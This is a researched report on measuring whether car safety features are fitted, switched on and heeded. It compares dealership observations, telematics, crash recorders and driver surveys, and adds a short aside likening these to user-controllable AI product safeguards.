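# Measuring whether deployed safety features are used or switched off

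## What it means for a safety feature to be used

Users can turn off many safety features. A driver can silence the alarm that sounds when a car drifts out of its lane, and the user of an AI product can often turn off a check that its maker built in to prevent harm. Reports on how widely such features have spread usually rely on a deployment count, which is the number of cars, accounts or products that have or offer a feature, whatever its setting. That number is an upper limit on how many features are protecting anyone. It includes features that are turned off and features that are on but achieve nothing because of worn road markings or an inattentive user. Most of what researchers know about the gap between deployment and protection comes from cars, where an observer can check the settings menu.

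### Four features in cars

Lane departure warning alerts the driver with a sound, light or vibration when the car leaves its lane without a turn signal. Lane-keeping assistance also automatically steers slightly or brakes lightly on one side for a brief moment to keep the car in its lane. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024) call this feature "lane departure prevention" in *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body.

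Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes without driver input when a collision is imminent, usually after a warning. Intelligent speed assistance gets the speed limit from road signs, a digital map or both, and warns the driver or slows the car when it exceeds the limit. European rules allow several types, but the driver must be able to override all of them, according to the European Transport Safety Council's notice *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*.

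People easily confuse lane-keeping assistance with lane centring, which steers continuously to hold the car near the middle of the lane. PARTS's *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024), a report from a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and the American road safety regulator, describes lane-keeping as momentary steering support when the car reaches a lane line, and lane centring as sustained support. Lane centring is a comfort function that a driver engages for a stretch of road, often together with cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead. The president of IIHS (2024) compared that combination to power windows or heated seats. Lane-keeping assistance would otherwise stay on standby for the whole trip, so switching it off removes a protection, while not engaging lane centring only gives up a convenience.

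### Five stages between the factory and a prevented crash

To call a safety feature "in use" can mean any of five things.

1. Fitted: the car has the equipment and software that the feature needs.
2. Switched on: the feature's setting is on at the time in question.
3. Able to operate: speed, weather, road markings and similar conditions allow the feature to work. The share of time in which they do is its availability.
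4. Heeded: the driver considers a warning and responds to it, instead of ignoring it or dismissing it by habit.
5. Effective: a crash or injury that would have happened does not happen.

Suppose an American hatchback is sold with lane departure warning and lane-keeping assistance in an optional package. If the first buyer declines the package, the car has neither feature, but the model still appears in the statistics as offering both. If the buyer takes the package but tires of alerts on a narrow street, they might turn the system off in the settings menu a few weeks later. In this car, the system stays off until someone turns it back on, so it may remain fitted but off through two more owners.

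Even if the buyer had left the feature on, road conditions could still stop it from working. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021) guarantees performance only in narrow conditions. Lane departure warnings must be active at least between 65 and 130 km/h (about 40 to 81 mph), and the required performance applies on straight, flat, dry roads with visible markings in good condition and no fog. The system need not work on roads without markings, because current technology depends on detecting them. When the car crosses a dashed line, the system must warn but need not steer. If our driver drifts towards a ditch on an unmarked lane at 30 mph, the feature may do nothing even when it is on, and the same could happen in a car that meets the European standard.

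If the hatchback drifts out of its lane on a well-marked highway at 60 mph, the steering wheel vibrates. The warning goes unheeded if the driver has learned to ignore the vibration after feeling it at hundreds of lane changes made without a turn signal. A more attentive driver may respond but steer back too late to stay on the road, in which case the warning is heeded but not effective. The warning is also not effective when a driver responds to it but was about to correct the drift anyway, though nobody would see that it had made no difference.

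Automatic emergency braking stops or slows the car whether or not the driver responds. Lane-keeping assistance depends more on the driver. It can correct a drift without help, but the driver can resist the steering.

The stages multiply. For all the lane drifts that would otherwise end in a crash, the share that the feature prevents is

P(fitted) × P(on, if fitted) × P(able to operate, if on) × P(heeded, if able to operate) × P(crash prevented, if heeded).

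With invented values of 90%, 80%, 60%, 50% and 50%, the result is about 11%, even though 90% of cars have the feature. The formula holds only if every factor is measured over the same events, here dangerous drifts, and published figures rarely are. Fitment is a share of cars, availability a share of driving time, and heeding a share of warnings. People who switch the feature off may also drift more or less than others. If they drift more, the share of cars with the feature on overstates the share of dangerous drifts that happen with it on.

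Researchers can sometimes estimate a feature's effect on crashes without knowing whether drivers left it on. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 American states, and compared crashes of cars with and without each feature. The equipment records show what each car had when it left the factory, but not whether the feature was on at the time of the crash. The study therefore measures the effect among the equipped, which is the change in crashes across everyone who has the feature, including those who switched it off.

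### Where deployment counts come from

In the United States, carmakers offered lane departure warning as standard or optional equipment on 20% of 2013 models and 88% of 2023 model series, according to Cox and colleagues, who used records from the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), IIHS's sister organisation. HLDI's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) splits the 88% into 65% of series with the warning as standard and 23% with it as an option. HLDI calculates the figure from a list with one entry for each combination of model year, make and series, marked "standard", "optional" or "not available". The entries are not weighted by sales, so a sports car that sells a few thousand a year counts as much as the country's best-selling pickup.

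HLDI matches the list to vehicle registrations to estimate how many cars have each feature. In 2023, 41% of registered vehicles belonged to a series that offered lane departure warning, but HLDI estimated that only 28% had it. The difference, 13% of registered vehicles, represents cars whose buyers could have had the feature but did not get it.

The 28% is an estimate because no American authority keeps the exact number. Goodall (2024), in *Methods to Estimate Advanced Driver Assistance System Penetration Rates*, found no state that records such features when it registers a car, and the standard for vehicle identification numbers has no place for them. Police reports are little help, since Texas crash records from March 2023 to July 2024 listed some form of automation in only 0.23% of the vehicles involved. HLDI therefore uses identification numbers that 13 manufacturers supplied, which show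 how many buyers took each option. It extends those rates to other cars by model year, size, class and price, or by model year and price alone where data are thinnest. Goodall compared HLDI's 2018 forecasts for 2022 with its later estimates for that year and found them very close. This supports the forecasts more than the estimates, because both depend on HLDI's own method of filling in missing data on options.

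PARTS obtained production data from nine manufacturers that together account for about 80% of the American market. Of 7.1 million cars from model year 2023, 92.5% had lane departure warning, 86.3% had lane-keeping assistance and 53.9% had lane centring. The data stop at the end of July 2023, and the manufacturers themselves decided which of their systems met the definitions, without a performance test. The report describes lane centring as available in "a little over half of new vehicle models", but the 53.9% is a share of cars, not models.

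The figure for Germany, that more than 80% of new cars have lane-keeping assistance, comes from *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025), which the engineering firm MdynamiX produced for the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations. The researchers used listings on used-car sites to estimate the share of cars with the feature in each registration year, then adjusted for listings that wrongly included or omitted it. This method covers individual cars and not just models, but its accuracy depends on what sellers write and on whether cars offered for resale are like the rest.

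| What the figure counts | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US model series of 2023 that offer lane departure warning | 88% | HLDI |
| US cars of model year 2023 with lane departure warning, nine manufacturers | 92.5% | PARTS |
| US registered vehicles in 2023 from a series that offered lane departure warning | 41% | HLDI |
| US registered vehicles in 2023 with lane departure warning (estimate) | 28% | HLDI |
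| New cars in Germany with lane-keeping assistance | over 80% | MdynamiX |

All four American figures are correct, but they measure different things, and the largest is more than three times the smallest. Most of that spread comes from the difference between new cars and all cars. The average American passenger vehicle is 12.8 years old, according to the National Safety Council, which also cites an HLDI forecast that 54% of registered vehicles will have lane departure warning by 2029. In Europe, the distinction between offered and fitted is fading for new cars because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) makes emergency braking, lane-keeping and intelligent speed assistance compulsory. As the share of new cars with a feature approaches 100%, it becomes less useful for measuring differences in protection. Those differences now arise at later stages, beginning with whether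 the feature is switched on. Cox and colleagues found lane systems switched on in 56% to 99% of the cars they observed, depending on the manufacturer.

### AI safeguards with an off switch

Some AI products have similar safeguards. A coding agent, a program that writes and runs software on a user's behalf, may show an approval prompt, a request for permission before it takes an action. Parental controls let a parent limit what a child can do with a chatbot, and content filters block certain kinds of material. The five stages apply here too because the protection depends on people's choices. A company can offer parental controls on every account while few parents set them up, and controls that are set up don't work if the child uses another account. A user may approve a prompt without reading it, or read it carefully and still misjudge the command. Unlike with cars, a software update can add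 a safeguard to millions of accounts in a day, so the deployment count may be nearly complete before anyone has used the feature. The person who controls a safeguard is also not always the person at risk, as with a parent and child.

### Two hard cases

A driver may leave lane departure warning on but turn its volume down to the minimum. Cox and colleagues would count this system as on, because they recorded a lane system as on if either the warning or the steering function was active, and a speed warning as on even if it was only visual. European law similarly requires that drivers be able to suppress audible warnings easily, and under the European Union regulation doing so must not disable anything else. It makes sense to call the feature switched on here too, since a car that also vibrates the wheel or steers itself back has lost only part of its protection. If the sound was the only warning,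 though, a driver who cannot hear it cannot heed it, and the failure should be counted as one of heeding. A survey of settings should therefore record the volume as well as whether the feature is on.

A speed warning with a high threshold looks similar but fails for a different reason. Some Volvo cars let the driver set the alert to sound only at 20 mph over the limit. At 15 mph over, the system is on and its alert would be loud enough to hear, but the threshold keeps it from sounding.

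The other case is an owner who does not know that the feature exists. If it came switched on from the factory and nobody has changed it, it counts as on, because this stage describes the feature's setting, not whether the owner chose it. Automatic emergency braking will protect this owner as well as any other. Warnings may be less useful, since an unexplained beep is hard to respond to sensibly and a driver may mistake a tug at the wheel for a fault. In a used car, the feature can be off without the new owner having made a choice, because the previous owner switched it off and the setting lasted. An observer would record the feature as fitted but off, while the new owner might say in a survey that the car does not have it.

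It is unclear how many such owners there are, but incomplete knowledge is common. In *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,466 drivers for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, mainly about adaptive cruise control and lane centring. Buyers of both new and used cars showed a moderate but incomplete understanding when tested. The sample came from an online crowdsourcing platform, so it may not represent drivers in general. The researchers recommended that manufacturers give anyone an easy way to find out which features a particular car has.

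## How often safety features in cars are found switched on

Reading the setting from the car is the most direct way to learn whether drivers leave a safety feature on. This gives an on-rate, the share of fitted features that are switched on. An on-rate needs a unit, because the share of cars can differ from the share of trips or driving time. Researchers have taken readings in dealers' workshops, from data that cars sent to their maker over a year of driving, and from recorders that store the last seconds before a crash. With each method, features meant to prevent front-to-rear crashes were on in more than nine in ten readings. For lane systems, the results ranged from about a third of cars to almost nine in ten.

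### Cars in for service

IIHS researchers first checked Hondas that customers had brought to two Virginia dealerships for servicing, Automotive Fleet reported. The first results covered 184 cars that had both lane departure warning and forward collision warning, which alerts the driver when the car is about to hit the vehicle ahead. Lane departure warning was on in about a third of the cars, and forward collision warning was on in all but one. According to ITS International, both features stayed on or off from one trip to the next until someone changed the setting. A single check therefore also gives some evidence about earlier trips.

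Such readings do not depend on what drivers remember or will admit, but they do not show who changed a setting or when.

In 2016 IIHS extended the method to nine makes. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2018), in *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies*, found lane systems switched on in 51% of 983 cars. Forward collision warning, with or without automatic emergency braking, was on in 93%. *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (IIHS, 2017) says the lane systems included some that only warn, some that steer or brake a drifting car back, and some that steer continuously. All of them stayed on or off until someone changed the setting. Use varied widely between models, and the active lane system in the Volvo XC90 was on in 86% of cases.

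The largest round of observations took place from August to October 2023. IIHS hired the research company Westat to supply observers, who practised on cars for sale before working in pairs at ten dealerships around Washington, DC. After a customer dropped off a car and the staff checked it in, an observer recorded its settings and mileage and photographed its identification number. HLDI used that number to look up the age and sex of the driver named on the insurance policy. Cox and colleagues excluded cars with fewer than 100 miles because their owners had hardly had time to form a preference. Lane systems were on in 87% of the remaining 2,384 cars, which were from model years 2017 to 2023.

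| Make | Cars observed | Warning or steering on | Steering on, among cars that had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 325 | 78% | 35% |
| Honda | 374 | 75% | 56% |
| Hyundai | 202 | 63% | 58% |
| Kia | 41 | 56% | 46% |
| Mazda | 718 | 99% | 97% |
| Volvo | 724 | 93% | 89% |
| All | 2,384 | 87% | 76% |

The last column of these results, from Cox and colleagues, covers lane-keeping assistance. Ford and Honda have similar rates if a warning alone counts as "on", but 42% of the Fords had only the warning active, so their drivers would have had to correct any drift themselves. A driver who has dozed off or fallen ill may not respond to a warning, and incapacitation plays a role in about a third of lane-drift crashes, according to an earlier study that IIHS cites. Kia's rate was the lowest at 56%, but it is based on only 41 cars, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 70%.

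Automatic emergency braking was on in 93% of 293 cars. The study counted only cars in which the system stays off once a driver switches it off. These were a minority, because carmakers had mostly either removed the off switch or made the system turn back on at the next start. The rate across all the cars at the dealerships studied was therefore almost certainly higher than 93%. Hyundais and Ford F-150 pickups made up most of the sample. The F-150 had the lowest rate, 86%, but Ford lets its owners disable the system partly because they may mount equipment such as a snow plough on the front bumper.

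The figures for speed warnings depend heavily on which makes had them. A visual warning was on in 70% of 1,214 cars, or 71% in the 2025 journal version by Cox and colleagues. Of those cars, 724 were Volvos, and 90% of the Volvos had it on. Without them the rate falls to about 42%, with Ford at 30% and Mazda at 22%. An audible warning was on in 14% of the 763 cars that offered one. All but 19 of the 763 were Volvos or Mazdas, so the 14% mainly describes those two makes. The other 19 were Hyundais and Kias, and 16 of them had the sound on, but that is too few cars to generalise from. Cox and colleagues suggest that the rate in Mazdas is low partly because the factory setting is off.

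Drivers who kept the visual warning on rarely raised its threshold enough to make it useless. Among cars with an adjustable threshold and only the visual warning on, about 70% had the threshold set to the speed limit and about 2% had it set to 15 or 20 mph over.

Features also tended to be switched off in the same cars, so some drivers went without several protections at once. After allowing for make, age, mileage and the insured driver's characteristics, Cox and colleagues found that cars with the lane system on were nearly twice as likely as those with it off to have the speed warning on. Multiplying the on-rates of two features would therefore give the wrong share of cars with both on.

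### How much of the rise from 51% to 87% is real

IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) reported that almost nine in ten drivers of cars with lane systems now keep them on. It presented this as a sharp improvement on 51% in 2016, and credited better designs and growing acceptance. There is good evidence that use has risen, but the increase is smaller than the two percentages suggest.

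The largest problem is the mix of makes. Mazda and Volvo each supplied about 30% of the 2023 sample, far more than their share of American sales. IIHS observers spent eight weeks on each of these makes, compared with four on Ford and Honda and two on Hyundai and Kia, because Mazda and Volvo were scarce in the 2016 study and offered speed warnings on more models than the others. Mazda and Volvo also happened to have the highest share of cars with lane systems switched on. Without them, 683 of 942 cars (73%) had a lane system on, and the rise since 2016 shrinks from 36 percentage points to 22. Giving each of the six makes equal weight produces 77%, a rise of 26 points.

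The equipment also changed. In 2016, 44% of the observed cars had lane-keeping assistance and the rest could only warn, but by 2023 the share with assistance was 99%. Cox and colleagues report that in 2016 drivers were 35% more likely to have a system on if it could steer or brake the car back. By that figure, about 44% of the warning-only systems and 60% of the others were on. If almost all the cars in the 2016 sample had had lane-keeping assistance, about 60% of systems would have been on instead of 51%. This is a rough calculation, since the 35% comes from a statistical model and may not apply evenly across makes. It suggests that about nine points of the rise came from carmakers fitting a different feature, not from drivers becoming more tolerant of the old one, though that may be just as good for road safety.

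With both adjustments, the figures are roughly 60% in 2016 and 73% in 2023. They are still not directly comparable, because the 2016 figure includes makes that did not take part in 2023.

Only Ford, Honda, Mazda and Volvo appear in both studies. Cox and colleagues compared cars from these makes that had lane-keeping assistance, which removes differences in make and equipment. The on-rate rose for Ford, Honda and Volvo. It stayed at 100% for Mazda, but the 2016 sample contained only two Mazdas with the system. That sample had 115 Fords and 73 Volvos but only 38 Hondas, too few to estimate Honda's 2016 on-rate to within ten percentage points. This comparison is still the best evidence that the on-rate really changed. It does not show whether the cause was a change in drivers or in cars, because carmakers had meanwhile moved many off switches from buttons into menus and replaced beeps with vibrations.

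Several other limitations affect the level of the 2023 figure more than the rise. The study covered only makes whose manufacturers accepted IIHS's invitation and named dealerships willing to host observers. It did not include General Motors or Toyota, the country's two biggest sellers. A manufacturer that expected embarrassing results could have declined, though there is no sign that any did so for that reason.

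All the cars came from dealers in one region, mostly in densely populated areas where residents have higher incomes and more education than the national average. None was more than about six years old. Owners who use an independent garage, or who drive mainly on narrow country roads, may treat lane systems differently. The 2016 observations also took place around Washington, so location cannot easily explain the increase, but using one region limits what the results can show about American drivers as a whole.

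Excluding automatic resets has little effect on the comparison, since both studies looked at lasting settings. In 254 Mazdas, a menu held the lasting setting, while a separate button turned the system off for the current trip only. Observers recorded the menu setting, which was on in all of them, so an owner who pressed the button on every trip would have counted as a user. Even if many owners did this, it would not explain the rise, because leaving these Mazdas out only lowers the overall rate from 87% to 85%.

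The observations support a narrower claim than the announcement made. Around Washington, drivers of at least three makes left lane-keeping assistance on more often in 2023 than in 2016. If Mazda and Volvo had made up close to their normal share of the sample, the share of cars with the feature on in 2023 would have been between 70% and 80%.

### A year of settings from General Motors cars

Inspecting a car in a workshop shows its settings at only one moment. *Large-Scale Field Test of Forward Collision Alert and Lane Departure Warning Systems* (Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2016) followed settings over time using telematics, the data that a car sends to its maker while in use. The researchers worked with General Motors and its OnStar service, which loaded a small program onto the cars of consenting owners. Each car's front camera module already recorded how long each feature had spent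 in each setting during a trip, and the program retrieved those totals after the engine was off. Between September 2013 and October 2014, 1,958 cars from 48 states provided data on 2.5 million trips and 18.8 million miles. The cars were Chevrolet Equinoxes, Cadillac SRXs and Cadillac XTSs from model year 2013, with a lane departure warning that could not steer the car.

Lane departure warning was on for 49.6% of driving time and forward collision warning for about 91%. Both figures are close to the 51% and 93% that IIHS found in 2016. Some of this agreement may be chance, since the studies covered different cars and used different units.

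The log also showed when owners switched off the lane warning, which was on when the cars left the factory. Flannagan and colleagues classed each trip by the setting active for most of it, then tracked the share of trips with the warning off as mileage grew. Over the first 10,850 miles, roughly a year's driving, that share rose from 38% to 78% in the Equinox, from 20% to 38% in the Cadillac SRX and from 32% to 40% in the Cadillac XTS. It then levelled off. The Equinox could warn only by beeping, while most Cadillac drivers used a vibrating seat.

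A survey of nearly new cars would therefore have produced a misleading on-rate. In the Equinox, the warning was on for about 62% of trips at the start of the period and 22% at the end, with no change to the car. This is less of a problem for the 2023 dealership study, where the average car had covered about 31,000 miles. In that sample, Cox and colleagues found that each additional 10,000 miles was associated with only a 2% lower likelihood of the lane system being on, and each additional year of age with a 2% higher one. These small, opposing effects fit the idea that most owners decide early whether to leave the system on.

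Drivers' use of forward collision warning followed a different pattern. They could choose a far, medium or near setting, which determined how early the alert came, or switch it off. Many began with the far setting, tried the others between about 5,000 and 25,000 miles, and then returned to it. The warning was set to far for 59% of driving time and switched off for 9%. The choice of timing may have given some drivers an alternative to switching the warning off, but the study did not test this.

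Because the log measured driving time, people who drove more counted more. They were also more likely to switch the lane warning off. The odds were about 40% higher for owners whose monthly mileage was one standard deviation above average. If one owner drives 20,000 miles a year with the warning off and another drives 10,000 with it on, the warning is on in 50% of the cars but for only 33% of the miles. Distance or driving time is usually the better unit for estimating protection, because a car can drift out of its lane only while it is being driven.

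The General Motors system kept detecting lane crossings when the driver switched the warning off, and recorded the alerts it would have given. The median rate was 48.4 alerts per 100 miles with the warning off and 37.4 with it on. Given the time spent in each setting, these medians imply that about 43% of unsignalled lane crossings happened with the warning on, compared with 50% of driving time. The share of driving time with the warning on would therefore somewhat overstate how often it was on when a car crossed a line without signalling.

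The difference has two possible causes. Drivers who drift out of their lane or neglect their turn signals may be quicker to turn the warning off, or the warning may teach drivers to stay in their lane and signal. The two effects cannot be separated using the log. Most of these crossings were also harmless, and some were deliberate lane changes without a signal, so the share of dangerous drifts that happened with the warning on could differ from the share for all crossings.

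The owners were not typical drivers. About 62% of the cars had a primary driver aged 60 or over, and all the owners subscribed to an OnStar diagnostics service and agreed to share their data in return for six free months. The odds of switching the lane warning off fell by about 1% with each year of age, so a younger group might well have had an on-rate below 49.6%. The figure may also be out of date, since newer lane systems can steer and many use quieter alerts.

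### Settings in the seconds before a crash

*EDR Reported Driver Usage of Crash Avoidance Systems for Honda Vehicles* (Wiacek, Firey and Mynatt, 2023) uses data recorded by cars that had crashed. Most new cars have an event data recorder, which stores information such as speed and braking from the moments around a collision. From model year 2016, Honda began recording the status of its crash avoidance systems as well, at half-second intervals for the last five seconds before a crash. The researchers, from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, found 150 such Hondas in the agency's national sample of crashes from 2017 to 2021 in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing.

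Forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking were on in 149 of the 150 cars. Lane departure warning and lane-keeping assistance were on in 73 cars (49%) and off in 77. The paper's abstract gives 49% as the share that was off, which its table contradicts. With 150 cars, the margin of error for the lane features is about eight percentage points either way.

A recorder can also show whether a feature that was on activated before a crash. In one case, a Honda Accord travelling at 96 mph came up behind a slower truck. The collision warning sounded three seconds before impact and automatic braking started 1.5 seconds before, but the driver did not brake until the last half second. Across the whole sample, the collision warning sounded in six crashes, and automatic braking also engaged in three of them. Neither lane departure warning nor lane-keeping assistance activated before any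 of the 150 crashes, including the 73 in which they were on. The sample included crashes of every type, and many did not involve a drift, so this is not evidence that the two features failed.

The 49% is well below the 75% that Cox and colleagues found for Hondas at dealerships, and the gap is too wide to be chance. Crashes prevented by lane-keeping assistance can explain very little of it. If the system prevents crashes, cars with it on will appear less often in crash data, but they would have to crash only about a third as often as cars with it off to turn a true on-rate of 75% into 49%. The reduction from lane systems is 8% to 17% in the studies that Wiacek and colleagues cite, and it applies only to crashes that involve leaving the lane.

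Ordinary differences between the crashed cars and those seen at dealerships probably matter more. The crashes happened two to six years before the dealership observations, involved some older designs, and came from across the country rather than one prosperous region. Drivers who switch lane systems off may also crash more often for reasons unrelated to the feature, such as speeding. Nobody can tell how much each difference contributed without a record of settings in similar Hondas that did not crash.

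### What a snapshot, a log and a crash recorder can each show

| Source | Moment of the reading | Lane systems on | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan and colleagues | On arrival for service, 2016 | 51% | Cars |
| Cox and colleagues | On arrival for service, 2023 | 87% | Cars |
| Flannagan and colleagues | Throughout each trip, 2013–14 | 49.6% | Driving time |
| Wiacek and colleagues | Last five seconds before a crash, 2017–21 | 49% | Crashed cars |

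Inspecting cars at a dealership is the easiest way to compare makes. An observer can open every menu and note details that an on/off record would miss, such as whether a Ford is set to steer or only to warn. However, the observer sees the settings at only one moment. This matters little if a car keeps its settings between trips, because they were probably the same the day before. But if a feature resets to on each time the car starts, an observer who checks it just after a start would find it on even if the owner switched it off on every trip. The dealership method therefore becomes less useful as more carmakers adopt automatic resets.

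A continuous log would catch that owner. It also shows how settings change with mileage and, if the car keeps detecting events while the feature is off, how many warnings the driver would have received. It is the only one of these methods that can estimate how often a feature was on when it was needed. It requires the carmaker's cooperation and the owner's consent, and researchers can analyse only what the car's software already records. Flannagan and colleagues lacked some of the measurements they had expected, including sideways acceleration, which would have helped them study responses to lane warnings. They also couldn't tell who was driving, so a changed setting in a shared car might mean that one person changed their mind or that two people wanted different settings.

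A crash recorder stores a feature's setting at the time of the crash, when it matters most, and the sample doesn't depend on dealers cooperating or owners volunteering for a study. Automatic resets aren't a problem, because the recorder stores the status on that trip. But data from crashed cars cannot show how often the feature is on in cars generally, and an "off" status doesn't show whether the driver switched it off that morning or a previous owner did so years ago.

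Event data recorders could eventually show how often safety features are switched on across many makes, but many carmakers do not store the necessary data. *NHTSA Crash Investigation Sampling System Event Data Recorder Data Element Benchmarking Study* (Wiacek, Firey and colleagues, 2025) examined recorder reports from 15 manufacturers for cars from model years 2022 to 2024. Seven manufacturers reported the status of automatic emergency braking, and only two reported the status of lane departure warning. American rules do not require recorders to store either. The study covered only one or two cars from most manufacturers, so other models may store more.

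The 2023 dealership observations appear to be the newest published on-rates from a sizeable sample of American cars. The 2025 journal version uses the same observations. MITRE's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, a 2026 study from the PARTS partnership, groups cars by their equipment, as the partnership's 2025 study did, not by whether the driver had left it on.

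## How many drivers say they switch features off

Researchers can ask drivers whether they switch features off. Surveys cost little and can reveal habits that a single reading of a car's settings misses, such as switching lane-keeping off after every start because the car automatically turns it back on. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, between 20% and 60% of respondents said they switched off at least one feature. Most of these figures count people who ever switch something off, not how often a feature is off, so they aren't directly comparable with the on-rates observed in cars, which look far better.

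### Surveys of European drivers

In January 2025 the polling company Deltapoll surveyed 1,561 UK car owners for the consumer organisation Which? and weighted the answers to represent the national population. Overall, 54% said they turned off at least one of five features at least some of the time. The figure was highest for speed assistance, at 46%, followed by lane-keeping at 42%, automatic emergency braking at 34%, drowsiness monitoring at 32% and blind-spot monitoring at 30%.

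The press release presents the 54% as a share of drivers in general. Passingham's *Is technology ruining new cars?*, the organisation's magazine article on the survey, limits it to drivers whose car has at least one such feature. The figures for single features probably also exclude drivers whose car lacks the feature. In another UK survey two months later, only 35% of drivers said their car had speed assistance, so it is very unlikely that 46% of all owners were turning it off.

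For that later survey, commissioned by the road safety charity Brake, the research company SurveyGoo asked 2,016 UK drivers from an online panel in March 2025, "Have you switched off any of these safety features?", and listed seven. Brake's *Vehicle safety technology* reports that 35% had switched off at least one. The full results, in Brake's *Choosing a new vehicle*, show that 65.0% had switched off none and 4.5% were not sure. The 35% therefore seems to include the unsure drivers, and only about 30.5% said they had switched something off. An earlier survey, in Brake's *Research finds drivers are switching off vital safety features in their car*, put the share at 41%, but the two figures are comparable only if Brake treated unsure drivers the same way both times.

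The 35% also covers only some of the 2,016 drivers. The results list 87 people who had switched off emergency braking and give their share as 5.7%, which implies that about 1,530 people answered the question. The numbers for the other six features imply the same total. The other 490 or so drivers probably didn't know what their car had, or said it had none of the features. If so, among drivers who said they had each feature, 14% or 15% had switched off emergency braking, 22% or 23% had switched off lane-keeping, and about a quarter had switched off speed assistance.

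The largest survey, conducted by MdynamiX for its FIA study, is one of the hardest to generalise from because motoring clubs distributed the online questionnaire and 92% of the 13,374 responses came from Germany, Austria and Denmark. It found that 30.7% of respondents very often switched lane-keeping assistance off and 29.7% did not use it. These figures cannot simply be added because they come from separate scales, one for switching off and one for use, and a driver who switches the feature off on every trip could appear in both groups. If the answers are accurate, between 31% and 60% of respondents very often switched the feature off, did not use it, or both.

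A large sample reduces only random error, but MdynamiX cites the number of responses when it calls the validity of its results "extremely high". The respondents chose to fill in a club's questionnaire about driver assistance, and the report describes them as frequent drivers with a strong affinity for technology. Almost 95% of the Danish respondents were men. This could bias the result in either direction. Annoyed drivers may be keener to respond, but drivers who know the systems well were much more satisfied with them.

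Professional drivers gave similar answers. The UADS Institute surveyed more than 500 truck drivers for the German Road Safety Council, and 59% said they did not keep their assistance systems on all the time. Trans.info's *More than half of truck drivers disable driver assistance systems* reports that 19% switched systems off frequently and 40% occasionally. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports that 56% of drivers switched off lane-keeping and 5% switched off emergency braking. If the 56% is a share of all respondents, nearly everyone who switched anything off switched off lane-keeping.

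The research company Censuswide surveyed 1,350 UK motorists in summer 2026 for the British car dealer Dick Lovett. According to Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech*, 21.3% disabled automatic emergency braking and nearly 18% avoided lane-keeping assistance. In the other surveys with figures for both features, drivers switched off lane-keeping more often than emergency braking.

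### Where the Australian 20% and 60% come from

Two Australian insurers published figures from 2025 that differ by a factor of three. The lower figure is from AAMI's *Car safety features giving Aussie drivers the ick* (2025). The research company Pureprofile surveyed a representative sample of 2,007 car drivers in June, and one in five said they had turned safety features off. Of that fifth, 45% had turned off or turned down lane departure warning or lane-keeping assistance (about 9% of all drivers surveyed), and 16% had done so with automatic emergency braking (about 3% of all drivers surveyed).

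Later accounts misstated which drivers the percentages referred to. Haghani, Vij and colleagues (2025), in *Driver assist technology saves lives*, reported that nearly 45% of drivers had turned lane-keeping off, five times the share in the survey. Smy, in *Australian drivers are turning off “annoying” safety systems, study shows*, listed "16 per cent of Australian drivers" alongside the 34% of UK drivers who turned off emergency braking. Smy also wrote that the survey covered more than 480,000 insurance claimants, but that was the number of claims the insurer had analysed separately.

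Collision Repair Mag's *Safety Switch* attributes the same one-in-five result to Monash University and a survey of more than 500 drivers. But its illustration is from AAMI's campaign, so it would be unwise to count this as a second survey confirming the first.

The 60% comes from IAG, Australia's largest general insurer. Paint & Panel reports that Pureprofile surveyed 2,024 drivers of cars with driver assistance features online for IAG in August 2025. Queensland University of Technology (QUT) is often named alongside the result because it worked with IAG on a wider project. QUT's page *Why is ADAS not fulfilling its potential to reduce road accidents?* describes that project's aims and lists IAG among its funders.

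IAG's head of research said that 60% of drivers "are actively turning off" safety features, which does not specify how often they do it. Libatique (2025), in *IAG studies driver use of ADAS to improve safety*, took this to mean that they had done so at some point. WhichCar wrote that they did it regularly. Mulach, in *Driver assistance tech can save lives*, wrote that "up to" 60% switched off at least one function. IAG's final report, quoted in Insurance News' *Call for driver training as high-tech safety features prove a turn-off*, says separately that "almost half" of drivers regularly switch features off, so the 60% probably includes people who do it only occasionally.

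The IAG study also found that 57% of drivers use the systems regularly. Hines concludes in *New IAG study* that only these drivers get the safety benefit. But if the 57% and the 60% who switch features off are shares of the same respondents, at least 17% of respondents do both. A driver who turns off lane-keeping only on narrow roads, for example, still has emergency braking there and both features everywhere else.

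The two insurers used the same research company two months apart, so most of the gap between 20% and 60% must come from who was asked and what they were asked. AAMI surveyed car drivers in general, while IAG surveyed only those whose cars had the features. If a third of AAMI's respondents had such a car, 20% of all its respondents would equal 60% of those with features to switch off, matching IAG's figure.

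It is hard to tell how close the real share was to a third. Davies, in *Australian drivers reluctant to trust new car safety tech, study finds*, reports a survey by the servicing company mycar in which 76% of Australian drivers said their car had some form of driver assistance. At that rate, AAMI's 20% would be 26% of the drivers whose cars have the technology. But Hines cites a forecast that about 40% of Australian vehicles will have it by 2031. If the share in 2025 was below 40%, the 26% would rise to more than 50%. The result also depends on what counts as driver assistance, since AAMI's list includes parking assistance, which many older cars have.

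| Survey | Respondents | Any feature | Lane-keeping | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which?, January 2025 | UK car owners | 54% | 42% | 34% |
| Brake, March 2025 | UK drivers | 31% | 22–23% | 14–15% |
| AAMI, June 2025 | Australian drivers | 20% | about 9% | about 3% |
| IAG, August 2025 | Australian drivers of equipped cars | 60% | – | – |
| MdynamiX, 2025 | Motoring-club respondents, mainly German and Austrian | – | 31% very often | – |
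| German Road Safety Council, published 2026 | German truck drivers | 59% | 56% | 5% |
| Dick Lovett, summer 2026 | UK motorists | – | nearly 18% | 21% |

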